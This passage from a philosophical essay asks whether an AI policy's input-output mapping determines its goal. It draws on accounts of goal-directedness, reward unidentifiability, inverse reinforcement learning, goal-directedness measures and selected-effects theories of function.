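We could try to distinguish the two agents by what they would have done if there had been a coin. The first would have stopped at it and the second would have walked past. Similarly, in Scheffler's own example of a dog trapped in a cave and pawing at the door, we can say that the dog would have left if the door had opened. But Tugby describes a complication raised by the philosopher Lowell Nissen. Perhaps it is freezing outside, and the dog would have felt the cold, changed its mind and stayed. We can't repair the account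 by adding "provided that its goal had not changed", because goals are what we were trying to define. Adding "in ideal conditions" seems to have the same problem, since we would need to know the dog's goal to know which conditions were ideal.

Tugby also asks whether the dog's goal explains what it would do, or the other way around. It's natural to think that the dog would leave because it wants to get out. Someone who defines goals by what would happen has to say instead that the dog has the goal because it would leave, and then needs another explanation for why it would leave.

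With a learned policy, we can test some of these hypotheticals. We can copy the agent, restore its memory to the same point and run it again with a coin in the corridor, which we can't do with the dog. This gives us better evidence about what the policy would do, but it doesn't answer Tugby's question about whether the goal explains the behaviour or is defined by it.

The philosopher Frederick Adams responded by proposing that a goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal, as a thermostat might represent its target by the position of the dial. The representation could exist even if the target never did. Okasha finds this the most promising option because the same behaviour is consistent with many different goals. But he doubts that it will cover everything biologists have called goal-directed, such as a tadpole's development into a frog.

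Scheffler's problem is real for accounts that define a purpose by behaviour, but it gives little support to the mapping view. The mapping specifies exactly how an agent moves in an empty corridor, but not what it is looking for there. To tell the coin-seeker from the key-seeker, we still have to see what they do with coins and keys, and then decide which of the many differences between their mappings matter.

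### Robust outcomes

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, keeps the idea of a constant outcome but doesn't require a target object. He starts from the kind of behaviour that people readily see as goal-directed, such as a squirrel raiding a bird feeder. It crawls along a thin branch, struggles with the wind and gets past a "squirrel-proof" collar. If it falls, it can start again from the ground. An outcome F is what Shea calls a robust outcome function of a system S if and only if it meets two conditions:

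- (i) S brings about F in response to a range of different inputs; and
- (ii) S brings about F under a range of different external conditions that are relevant to success.

Only some differences in inputs and external conditions count. A device that responds to a temperature of 20°C might also respond at 19.5°C, but Shea wouldn't count these as different inputs, because the device treats them as the same kind of thing. A temperature of 20°C and an increase in light would count as different inputs if each triggered the response. The position of the planets is an external condition, but it is usually irrelevant. The position of the nearest gap in the trees is relevant for a plant scattering seeds in a forest, because it affects where a seedling can grow.

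Shea's main example is reaching for an object. In one kind of experiment, the target moves during a rapid eye movement, so the person doesn't notice, but the hand still changes course and reaches it. In another, people wear goggles that shift everything they see by 15 degrees. At first they miss by nearly that amount, but over repeated attempts they learn to touch the target again.

After someone has adapted to the goggles, the same image on the retina leads to a different arm movement than it did before. If the mapping from images to movements identified the goal, the person would have acquired a new goal, even though only their way of touching the target has changed. Including the person's learning history in the input could account for this change with a single mapping. But that mapping would be different for people with damage to the cerebellum, who correct their reaches in mid-movement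 without adapting to the goggles, even though they are surely still trying to touch the target.

Something can reliably end in one place without having a robust outcome in Shea's sense. He imagines a ball that shakes itself. In a rough, shallow crater, it would reach the bottom from many starting positions, but it shakes the same way whatever is happening around it, so it isn't responding to inputs.

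The always-right policy from the corridor resembles the shaking ball. It gets the agent to cell 5 from every cell, but it would step right whatever it observed. By Shea's standard, reaching cell 5 is not a robust outcome of that policy, whereas reaching the coin is a robust outcome of the coin-seeking policy. By contrast, the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained in CoinRun dodged enemies and obstacles on the way to the end of the level. They were responding to what they observed, so reaching the end is a much better candidate for a robust outcome.

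Some philosophers go further and require a goal-directed system to use different means in different circumstances. Denis Walsh, for instance, has proposed that it must select from a repertoire of actions. Shea disagrees, and includes systems that use the same means every time. A rubbery arm can get a peg into a hole by shaking it in all directions, and a plant can get a seed into a sunlit gap by scattering seeds everywhere. Natural selection will typically make the plant sensitive to seasonal cues, so that it scatters seeds at the right time, but the plant always scatters them in the same way. Shea includes such cases because natural selection often produces such strategies, and because the connection he sees between robust outcomes and the processes that favour them holds here too.

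If he is right, a purpose can allow several outputs for one input but doesn't have to, so it isn't necessarily less exact than a mapping. In the bottom row of the grid, for example, the purpose of reaching the corner by the shortest route allows only one move.

The objection is also ambiguous, because Shea uses "output" for bodily movements, actions and the consequences of actions. Potting a ball at pool is an output, and so is winning £50 by doing so. The sixteen policies differ if the outputs on the grid are moves, but if the outputs are final positions, all sixteen share a very simple mapping from every starting cell to the bottom-right cell. That mapping depends on the open grid as well as the policy. If someone blocks the centre, only four of the sixteen policies still reach the corner from all the remaining cells.

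### Does the mathematical function identify the goal?

The best case for mappings is that mathematical explanation has succeeded in the study of the brain. Egan (2017), in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, describes how scientists explain a capacity by finding the mathematical function that a system computes. For example, people can hold their eyes still for twenty seconds or more in complete darkness, so the brain must keep track of where the eyes are pointing. One model explains this with a network in the brainstem that is mathematically an integrator, because it keeps a running total of signals about the eyes' velocity.

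An integrator would still be an integrator if it were part of a ship's navigation system, or if it served no useful purpose. Egan calls this kind of mathematical description "domain-general, environment-neutral" and regards that as a strength. Mathematicians already understand integration, so one familiar rule explains what might otherwise look like a jumble of inputs and outputs. The rule also predicts outputs that nobody has observed yet, and predicts them step by step, which a purpose can't do.

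This is a good reason to look for the functions that learned policies compute, but it is less clear that it bears on what makes a goal the goal it is. Egan wants to explain how a system manages to do something, such as see or grasp, and accepts that the mathematical description can't explain this without facts about the system's normal environment. In one theory of vision, the brain works out the shape of a moving object by finding the only rigid structure that fits several views of it. This works because most objects in our world keep their shape as they move. If most objects changed shape as they moved, as jellyfish do, a brain could compute the same function and fail to see their shapes. We identify the capacity by its use, and then explain it by the mathematics and the environment together.

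Another of Egan's examples suggests that the function and the goal come apart completely. In a theory of reaching, the brain computes how far and in which direction the hand has to move by subtracting one position from another:

displacement = target position − hand position.

If the hand is at (2, 1) and a cup is at (5, 3), the displacement is (3, 2). If the person wants a pen at (0, 3) instead, the displacement from the same starting point is (−2, 2). The goal has changed, but the function is still subtraction. The target is one of the function's inputs, so the function can't distinguish reaching for the cup from reaching for the pen.

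A defender of mappings could answer by holding the target fixed. The rule that takes each hand position to a displacement is then different for the cup and the pen. This separates the two goals, but it also separates different ways of reaching for the same object. An arm that covered only half of the remaining distance with each movement would follow a different rule, although it would get as close to the cup as we liked. To count it as reaching for the cup, we have to ignore how its movements differ and look at where they are heading.

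Egan accepts something close to this in *Content is pragmatic* (Egan, 2020), a review of Shea's book. Egan agrees that we would miss real patterns if we listed only the immediate causes that affect an organism and the movements that follow. Many different inputs can indicate the same distant state of the world, and many different movements can lead to the same distant result. But Egan denies that we need to say anything inside the organism represents those distant things. In Egan's view, the correlations between the organism's internal structures and the world provide the explanation, and talk of representation is a convenient shorthand. Egan therefore disagrees substantially with Shea about representation, but both accept that different movements can belong together because of their outcome.

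Some philosophers think we need purposes even to say which mathematical function a system computes. Suppose a device gives a high voltage when both of its inputs are high, and a low voltage otherwise. If high stands for 1 and low for 0, it is an AND-gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high stands for 0 and low for 1, the same device is an OR-gate, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. The voltages fit both readings equally well. *Teleofunction in the service of computational individuation* defends choosing between them by what the device is for in its wider surroundings. This would count against Egan's view that the function a system computes is independent of its use. But this ambiguity matters less for the agent on the grid, because moving right and moving down are different movements however we label them.

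## Does an input-output mapping determine a single goal?

One purpose can allow many policies, and even a complete description of an agent's policy can fit many purposes. Suppose an agent in the corridor would step right in all twenty situations. It might be trying to reach the right-hand wall, or it might be looking for the coin and wrongly assuming that coins are always on the right. Its moves would be the same in either case.

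Researchers usually study this problem with reward functions, which specify precisely what a policy might be pursuing. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy earns a higher expected total reward. Every policy is optimal for infinitely many reward functions, so we can't identify a policy's goal just by finding a reward function for which it is optimal.

### Rewards that fit any policy

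Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give two reward functions that fit any deterministic policy. One pays for copying the policy π:

R_π(s, a) = 1 if π takes action a in state s, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π receives a reward of 1 at every step, the maximum possible. For the policy that always steps right, the reward is 1 for each step to the right and does not depend on the coin. If a policy sometimes chooses at random, we can give a reward of 1 for any action it has some chance of taking.

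The other reward is always 0, so every policy earns the same total and is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the subject, calls such solutions "silly".

Neither reward looks much like a goal. A constant reward gives an agent no reason to do one thing rather than another. The copying reward does give it a reason, but only restates the mapping, so π can't fail to achieve it, whereas it could fail to achieve a purpose.

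### Reward shaping

Other alternatives are harder to dismiss. Engineers sometimes add small payments to a reward to guide an agent while it learns. One way to do this without changing which policies are optimal is to add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Here Φ assigns any number we like to each state, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives t turns from now counts γᵗ times as much as one that arrives now. *Inverse RL*, a set of course notes, traces this approach to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell.

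We can see why this works by adding up the extra rewards over a whole episode. The first is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, is γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and so do all the later pairs. If Φ is 0 once the episode has ended, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent started but not on what it did.

The individual rewards can still be very different. Suppose the coin is in cell 5, the agent starts in cell 3 and γ is 0.9. Let Φ be the number of the agent's cell, except that Φ is 0 once the agent reaches the coin and the episode ends.

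| Behaviour from cell 3 | Original total | Shaped payments | Shaped total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the coin | 0.9 | 0.6, then −3 | −2.1 |
| Stay put for ever | 0 | −0.3 every turn | −3 |

Both totals have fallen by 3, so going to the coin is still better by 0.9. Yet the new reward penalizes the agent 3 points for touching the coin. If we looked only at that penalty, we might conclude that the agent's goal was to avoid coins.

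A reasonable reply is that these are two descriptions of one goal, as 20°C and 68°F are two descriptions of one temperature. The cancellation doesn't depend on how the corridor works, so the two rewards favour the same policies however we rearrange the walls, as long as γ stays the same. If we count two rewards as different goals only when they favour different behaviour somewhere, shaping doesn't produce new goals.

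### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a policy. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) describe the reverse task of trying to recover the reward from observed optimal behaviour. They wanted to use it to teach machines skills by example and to discover what natural systems are optimising.

They worked out exactly which rewards fit a known policy in a known environment. Let V(s) be the total discounted reward that the policy can expect from state s. The policy is optimal if and only if, in every state, no other action would lead to a next state with a higher V on average. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write this condition as

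(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

P_a is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action a, P_π is the same table for the policy's choices, and I is the identity matrix. (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the list of values V.

We can work this out by hand for a corridor of three cells with no coin. The agent always steps right, and once it reaches cell 3 it stays there against the wall. On each turn it earns r₁, r₂ or r₃, depending on which cell it is in. With γ = 0.9, the condition reduces to two inequalities:

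r₂ ≤ r₃ and r₁ ≤ 0.1r₂ + 0.9r₃.

The obvious solution is (0, 0, 1), which rewards only the last cell. But (0, 0.5, 1) also works, so the agent may value the middle cell too. Even (0.8, 0, 1) works, although it gives a high reward for the first cell, which the agent always leaves. The agent gives up 0.8 a turn because it can soon get 1 a turn forever. The constant reward (1, 1, 1) also works, as it does for any behavior.

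Ng and Russell added a rule for choosing among the solutions. It favours rewards that make the policy's action much better than the next best one, and it penalises large rewards so that most states have zero reward. This is a sensible way to get a usable answer, but Amin and Singh call such rules heuristics. The agent's behaviour does not show that its goal is the simplest or most sharply defined one that fits.

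### Mistakes or different goals?

Inverse reinforcement learning becomes harder if the agent may choose badly. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a "planner", a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. A pair fits a policy π if p(R) = π.

For any policy and any reward, some planner maps the reward to the policy, since a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that policy. Even without such an extreme planner, several goals can fit the same behavior. An agent that always steps right could want to reach the right-hand wall and plan well, or want the coin and plan badly. And if a skilled planner with reward R explains the behavior, so does a planner with the opposite reward, −R, that always chooses the worst action according to −R. An agent that appears to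 seek coins might therefore want to avoid them and plan as badly as possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help us choose between pairs, if we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair. Any pair that fits π contains enough information to produce π, so it can't be much simpler than π itself. The pair "ignore the reward and do π" contains almost nothing else, so it is about as simple as possible. For a coin-seeker, this pair amounts to "step towards the coin, whatever the reward". Moving the coin from the planner to the reward wouldn't make the explanation much simpler. The reversed explanation is also about as simple as the original, since it only adds two minus signs.

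They argue, less formally, that the explanation most people would accept is more complicated because it has to specify the size of each mistake. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what these people want would have to include how much of each price was a mistake.

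People still manage to agree about each other's goals. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) tested this with a maze game in which an agent collects one of three coloured gems, some of them behind doors that need single-use keys. In some of the sixteen paths participants watched, the agent used up its keys too early and could no longer reach the gem it wanted. A computer model that allowed for short-sighted planning matched people's judgements about the agent's goal better than the alternatives did. Armstrong and Mindermann would say that people agree because they share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and which mistakes are reasonable. They argue that we can't learn these assumptions from behaviour alone.

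The argument assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy and can predict everything the agent does, so watching it for longer wouldn't help. This counts against the idea that we can identify a goal from a complete mapping. It doesn't show that two policies with the same mapping can have different goals, since someone could reply that both fit the same long list of possible goals. To reject that reply, we would need some reason to say that one agent wants the coin and is making a mistake while the other wants the wall.

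### What more observation can settle

In practice we rarely know the whole mapping, and much of our uncertainty about the goal comes from that. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), the best of four prediction models named an agent's goal correctly in about 14% of cases after seeing a tenth of its path, and in about 59% after seeing nine tenths. Accuracy fell to about 56% when the model saw the complete path, so the goal often remained uncertain even then.

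Amin and Singh distinguish uncertainty that more observation can remove from uncertainty that it can't. In their example, an agent on a grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that another square, y, is somewhat rewarding too and the agent passes through it when it is on the way. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls so that x is at least eleven steps away and y is at most four. If the agent then goes to y, y must be worth something to it.

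An experimenter who can change the environment in any way can provably recover the rewards almost completely, using a two-stage method.

1. The experimenter gives the agent choices between pairs of states, where it can stay in one or move to the other. The preferred states go into another round, as in a knockout tournament, until only the best remains. A similar tournament finds the worst.
2. For each other state, the agent can either stay there or accept a gamble between the best state and the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is almost indifferent. If it is indifferent when the chance of the best state is 0.3, the state is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.

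Each experiment can test many states at once, so the number of experiments needed grows very slowly with the number of states. With 100 states, about 21 experiments are enough to find every reward to within 0.01.

Some ambiguity remains because multiplying all the rewards by a positive number or adding the same amount to each doesn't change behaviour. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) are equivalent. Amin and Singh compare this to measuring in dollars or cents. Also, no experiment can rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything and has behaved this way by chance.

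The proof also relies on strong assumptions. The agent must understand each new environment and act optimally in it, and its reward must depend only on the state and never change. Learned policies often don't meet these assumptions. If we move the coin and a policy keeps stepping right, we can conclude that the coin isn't its goal only if we are sure that the policy could detect the move and respond correctly. Otherwise, we again can't tell whether it made a mistake or has a different goal.

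### Knowing the goal but not the beliefs

Even if we knew an agent's goal, we might not be able to predict what it would do in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It has learned exactly how often each treatment leads to a good outcome, and it picks the one it expects to work better. Doctors now want to use it for patients who take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a certain level.

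The AI's choice depends on what it believes about causes. Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that fit everything in training but have opposite implications once the second drug is involved. Their equations imply the following rates of good outcomes.

| | In training, under either set of beliefs | With the second drug, beliefs A | With the second drug, beliefs B |
|---|---|---|---|
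| Treatment 0 | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An AI with beliefs A would choose treatment 1, and one with beliefs B would choose treatment 0. They would behave differently even though they had the same goal and had learned equally well. Someone who identified goals by mappings would have to say that the two AIs had different goals.

Bellot and colleagues also prove exactly when an observer can rule out a choice. In the simplest case, where the AI has no other information about the patient, we can be sure that it won't choose treatment 0 if and only if

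P₁(z, good) + P₀(z, bad) > 1.

Here z is the blood pressure that the second drug produces, and P₁ and P₀ are probabilities in training under treatments 1 and 0. In the example the sum is only 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. It could not have exceeded 0.8, because only 40% of patients had that blood pressure in training. We can make this kind of prediction only if the new condition was common in training.

Observing the AI in several environments narrows the possibilities. But if it learns that something has changed without learning what, its earlier behaviour can't rule out any later choice, however much of that behaviour we have seen. The same is true if we don't know how the AI's real goal relates to the outcome we have been measuring. If we know that the two usually agree, we can again narrow the possibilities, though by less. These are limits on what we can prove from behaviour alone, so a forecaster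 who is willing to guess at the AI's beliefs may still predict its choices well.

### The goal that predicts best

In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's terms, we take the "intentional stance" when we predict a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals. For example, we can predict when a bear will hibernate by supposing that it expects food to be scarce in the cold. On Dennett's view, the success of such predictions justifies saying that the bear has beliefs, and we don't need to find them in its brain. If he is right, we should ask which goal is most useful for predicting a policy's behaviour, not just which goals are consistent with it.

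*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turned this into a score, which measures how much better we can predict a policy if we suppose that it is pursuing a certain goal. An earlier method (Laurent Orseau and colleagues, 2018) instead estimated the probability that a system was an agent and not "just a device".

The method starts with a utility function U, which scores outcomes. For each average score that an agent could achieve, it finds the most random policy that achieves that score. This gives a range of predictions, from an agent that pursues U perfectly to one that acts at random. The goal-directedness of a policy π is then

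MEG_U(π) = max E_π[Σ (log π*(D | observations) − log(1/n))].

D is a decision with n options, the sum is over all decisions, and the maximum is over the predicting policies π*. E_π is the average when the agent actually follows π. The formula compares the accuracy of the best prediction based on U with that of a random guess.

In their example, a mouse chooses between left and right, and cheese is equally likely to be on either side. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The best prediction gives each choice its true probability, so its average accuracy is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A blind guess has an accuracy of log ½ = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is the difference, 0.19. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, it is 0.69.

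The same formula gives a useful result for a small version of the corridor problem in which one mouse always goes to the cheese and another always goes right.

| Mouse | Where the cheese is | Score for getting cheese | Score for ending up on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese | Always right | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always goes right | Always right | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese | Either side | 0.69 | 0 |
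| Always goes right | Either side | 0 | 0.69 |

The score separates the two mice only once the cheese moves. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the situations in which we observe a policy. They suggest that real goals might be those that keep predicting behaviour when circumstances change, but leave that for later work.

Prediction rules out one of the trivial rewards. A constant utility makes every outcome equally good, so it can predict no better than a blind guess and always scores 0. The copying reward is harder to rule out. If U can depend on the policy's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the researcher choose which outcomes U can depend on, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. This is reasonable, but the researcher has then already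 decided what sort of thing could be a goal.

The score can also be higher for a narrower goal than the one we had in mind. MacDermott and colleagues tested optimal policies on a grid with a cliff along one edge, and gradually enlarged the target area. The score for reaching the target fell, since more policies could reach it by luck. When they searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest squares of the target. A utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better than the real reward did.

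The score also doesn't reliably separate ends from means. If a mouse's actions affect its hunger only through whether it eats the cheese, it scores at least as high for eating the cheese as for satisfying its hunger. A mouse that always runs away from cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as easy to predict from where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues note that we could add a minus sign in such cases.

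### Allowing for ability

An agent may do badly at a task because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two in language models, which are systems trained to produce text. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with the agent's abilities − random performance).

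Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices average 15 cm, the model's abilities would allow 18 cm, and it actually averages 17 cm. Its score is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. A weak model can score 1 if it fully uses the ability it has.

The researchers estimated ability by testing each part of the task separately. For example, the models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement contained random errors. In one test, the models only had to report the height of a single block. In another, they had to build the tallest two-block tower, which required measuring the blocks first. All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor tower without doing so.

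Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, and they ranked similarly across four kinds of task. Telling one of them to "really go for it" improved the towers it built, but not to the level its abilities allowed. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The more lasting result is that a model can fail to use its full ability on a task, and that this shortfall can be measured.

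However, this measure takes the goal as given, so it doesn't help us discover it. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early might therefore be putting little effort into the tower, or it might be pursuing brevity effectively.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a map of a grid and asked it to reach a target square. The model did worse on larger grids and on those with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. Then they added a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key. We could call this a distraction or a weak desire for keys. Arghal and colleagues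 concluded that behaviour wasn't enough and also examined the model's internal states.

### No cheese, a stone and two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that such scores don't measure an objective property of an agent. They first take away the mouse's cheese. As in the empty corridor, no route leads to cheese, so the mouse's behaviour can't show whether it is looking for any. They then replace the mouse with a stone. Since a stone can't move, staying where it is would be its best possible behaviour even if it wanted cheese. In a third case, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so we can't tell whether it wanted to end up there.

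MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may be enough to answer the stone example. A mouse with no cheese around scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese for the same reason. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that every possible behaviour then scores 0, so the mouse is as goal-directed as it could be. This seems a strained reading of the score, which MacDermott and colleagues treat as a measure of evidence. They say that a lack of evidence needn't mean a lack of goal-directedness. On that reading, 0 is the correct score, because we can't learn whether a mouse likes cheese by watching it where there isn't any. But the mouse may then have a goal that its score doesn't show, which fits badly with Dennett's idea that goals are whatever helps us predict behaviour.

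Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that allowing for ability could help with the stone and the black hole, but it isn't clear that it does. A stone's actual, random and best possible performance are all the same, so the formula from Everitt and colleagues divides 0 by 0.

Their objection about detail is more serious. For any description of a goal, we can add a condition and get a slightly different goal that also fits the behaviour so far. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might or might not settle for cream cheese, or for cheese that it could eat only tomorrow. A tennis player may want to win a match or to win it by a certain margin.

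We can often test such differences. If we swap the cheddar for mozzarella and the mouse loses interest, "any cheese" was too broad a description of its goal. We can't test every condition, but we may not need to. Someone who wants to know where the mouse will go can ignore any difference that would never affect its route. This won't satisfy anyone who thinks the mouse has one exact goal, but ordinary human goals may not be exact either. A person who wants some cheese may never have considered whether buffalo mozzarella would do.

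In a final case, two mice compete for the same cheese. If one walks away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or it may have a poor sense of smell. To tell which, we need to know what it thinks the other mouse will do, which depends on what the other mouse thinks about it. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the calculations soon become impossible, and that researchers should study such agents in realistic simulations without first assigning each of them a goal. They think the existing scores still have some use if researchers state their assumptions and apply the scores in suitable settings.

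### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Abel and colleagues make a more general version of this claim, arguing that we can say whether something is an agent only relative to a "reference frame", a set of choices that the observer makes in advance. One choice is where the system ends and its surroundings begin. For someone exploring with a stick, the stick could count as part of the person or part of the world. Other choices are which causes to consider and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. The observer also needs a principle to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones. Without it, we could say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, or of rolling downhill.

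Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which may be too strong. A train's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but once we choose the ground as our frame, the speed is a matter of fact. Similarly, once we decide to consider only where the mouse ends up and where the cheese is, the facts determine the mouse's score. Abel and colleagues mention usefulness as one possible way to choose a frame. If we want to predict what a policy will do when the coin moves, a frame that leaves out the coin is a bad choice.

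We can also ask whether two policies have the same goal without knowing whether a rock really has one. We can use one frame for both policies and see whether the same goal predicts their behavior equally well as circumstances change. In the original corridor, any frame that includes the coin's position will distinguish the coin-seeker from the policy that always steps right.

But if the scores depend only on behaviour and the environment, no choice of frame will separate two policies that have the same mapping. Everitt and colleagues test an agent's abilities separately, but those tests are just more inputs and outputs. Two agents could both always step right, one looking for the coin in the wrong place and the other heading for the wall. They would get the same score on every behavioural test. If their goals differ, the difference has to come from something else, such as how training produced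 each policy or what happens inside it.

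## Can training give a policy a purpose?

Two agents that always step right in the corridor may have learned to do so from different rewards, one for getting coins and the other for touching the wall. Many philosophers think that a history of this kind gives a thing its purpose. If this is true of training, two policies with the same input-output mapping could have different purposes.

### Effects that explain their causes

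It sounds backwards to explain a heart by what it does, since a heart has to exist before it can pump. In 1973, Larry Wright proposed a definition that removes the mystery. The function of a thing S is to do F if and only if

- F is a consequence of S's being there; and
- S is there because it does F.

Today's hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, so no effect has to come before its cause. In 1984, Ruth Millikan built a larger theory on a similar idea. In her theory, a thing belongs to a family of copies and gets its function from the earlier members.

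Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, gives three reasons to define a trait's function by its history. This approach distinguishes functions from by-products, and it explains how a broken arm can keep its function, since the break doesn't change the history of arms. It also makes sense of biologists who explain why zebras have stripes by saying that the stripes are for deterring biting flies.

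Wright's definition, however, counts too many effects as purposes. In 1976, Christopher Boorse imagined a hose that leaks gas and poisons anyone who comes to repair it. The leak persists because it poisons people, so by Wright's definition, the leak is for poisoning people. Shea mentions a similar case in which a small rock stays in place on a river bed because it holds up a larger one, but nobody thinks that is what the small rock is for.

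A common response is to require selection. Animals with hearts that pumped well left more offspring than their rivals, but the leak had no rivals. On this "selected effects" account, a thing's function is the effect for which selection favoured it. Defenders usually have reproduction in mind, which makes the account hard to apply to neural networks, because their parameters (weights) don't have offspring.

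### Selection without reproduction

Garson argues that a thing can have a function without reproducing. In newborn rats, several neurons connect to each muscle fibre, but two weeks later only one is still connected. The remaining connection, or synapse, outlasted the others without making copies of itself. Garson says its function is whatever it did that caused it to last. In his generalised account, a function is an activity that helped a thing either to reproduce or to persist better than others in the same population.

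If a kitten has one eye covered from birth, most neurons in its visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye. Disuse alone can't explain this, because a kitten that can't see with either eye keeps the usual number of neurons that respond to both. Researchers inferred that the synapses compete, and that those for the open eye drive out those for the covered one.

Without a competition requirement, the account would face a counterexample like the gas hose. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but being hard isn't their function. Garson replies that scattered rocks aren't a population, since one rock's survival makes no difference to another's. Rocks in a pile do grind each other down, but each rock mostly affects its neighbours. In a pyramid of ten rocks, only 18 of the 45 possible pairs touch, a ratio of 0.4. For synapses competing over one muscle fibre, the ratio of interacting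 pairs is close to 1. Garson suggests either setting a threshold for this ratio, which he admits would be somewhat arbitrary, or treating "population" as a matter of degree.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think the weights of a trained network can have a function. They describe training as artificial selection, and say that the function of a configuration of weights depends on how it helps to reduce the network's error. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) compares a network's random initial weights to the variation in a natural population, and describes training as strengthening the useful patterns among them and weakening the rest.

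Garson's account makes it doubtful that training can give a policy a purpose, and he offers it only for biological functions. Gradient descent, the usual training method, nudges each weight of a single network in the direction that reduces the error, rather than trying out many networks and keeping the best. One weight can therefore grow without another shrinking. Hebb's rule describes a similar process in brains, in which a connection grows stronger when one neuron often activates another. Garson says that this process creates no new functions by itself because it involves no competition.

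A policy's actions compete with each other, even if its weights don't. Suppose an untrained agent in cell 3 of the corridor steps left, steps right or stays put with a probability of one third each. The probabilities must add up to 1, so training can't make one action more likely without making another less likely. The three actions compete for a single turn, much as synapses compete for a single fibre. Garson accepts that trial-and-error learning creates functions, and suggests that it works by keeping one behavioural disposition over another. His account therefore more strongly supports the claim that a policy's behaviour has a purpose than the claim that each of its weights has one.

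Millikan's theory offers a less direct way for a policy to get a purpose. She distinguishes a thing's direct function from a derived one, which it gets from whatever produced it. If engineers built a training algorithm to increase reward, the policies it produces would have the derived function of increasing reward, whether or not anything competed during training. Garson finds this unnecessarily roundabout for brains. The theory also tends to give policies very general purposes, since every policy the algorithm produces would be for increasing reward.

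### Learning from feedback

Shea doesn't try to show that learning is a kind of selection. He simply lists the processes that can give an output a function. An output is a "stabilised function" of a system if producing it has systematically

- contributed to the evolutionary success of systems that produce it;
- contributed, through learning, to the system's disposition to produce it; or
- helped the organism that produces it to survive.

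The list excludes the leaking hose because the hose is not an organism and neither evolves nor learns. Shea defends the list, which can look like a convenient way to avoid counterexamples, by arguing that in nature these three processes tend to go together with robust outcomes. Robust outcomes are those that a system brings about from varied inputs and in varied conditions.

Learning from feedback is the process that matters most for trained policies. Suppose a child learns to clap because a parent smiles when she does it. According to Shea, her clapping then has the function of making the parent smile, whatever hands evolved for. The feedback doesn't have to be good for the learner. A rat may learn to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its brain, and its lever-pressing acquires a function even though it harms the rat's health and reduces its chances of breeding.

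This suits reinforcement learning well, because engineers can reward whatever they like. In the corridor, stepping right from cell 4 led to the coin and earned a reward, which made the agent more likely to step right again. Reaching the coin helped to stabilise the behaviour, so it is a candidate for the behaviour's purpose. (The same step also took the agent to the right-hand end, and it is a further question which effect counts.)

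### Functions and goals

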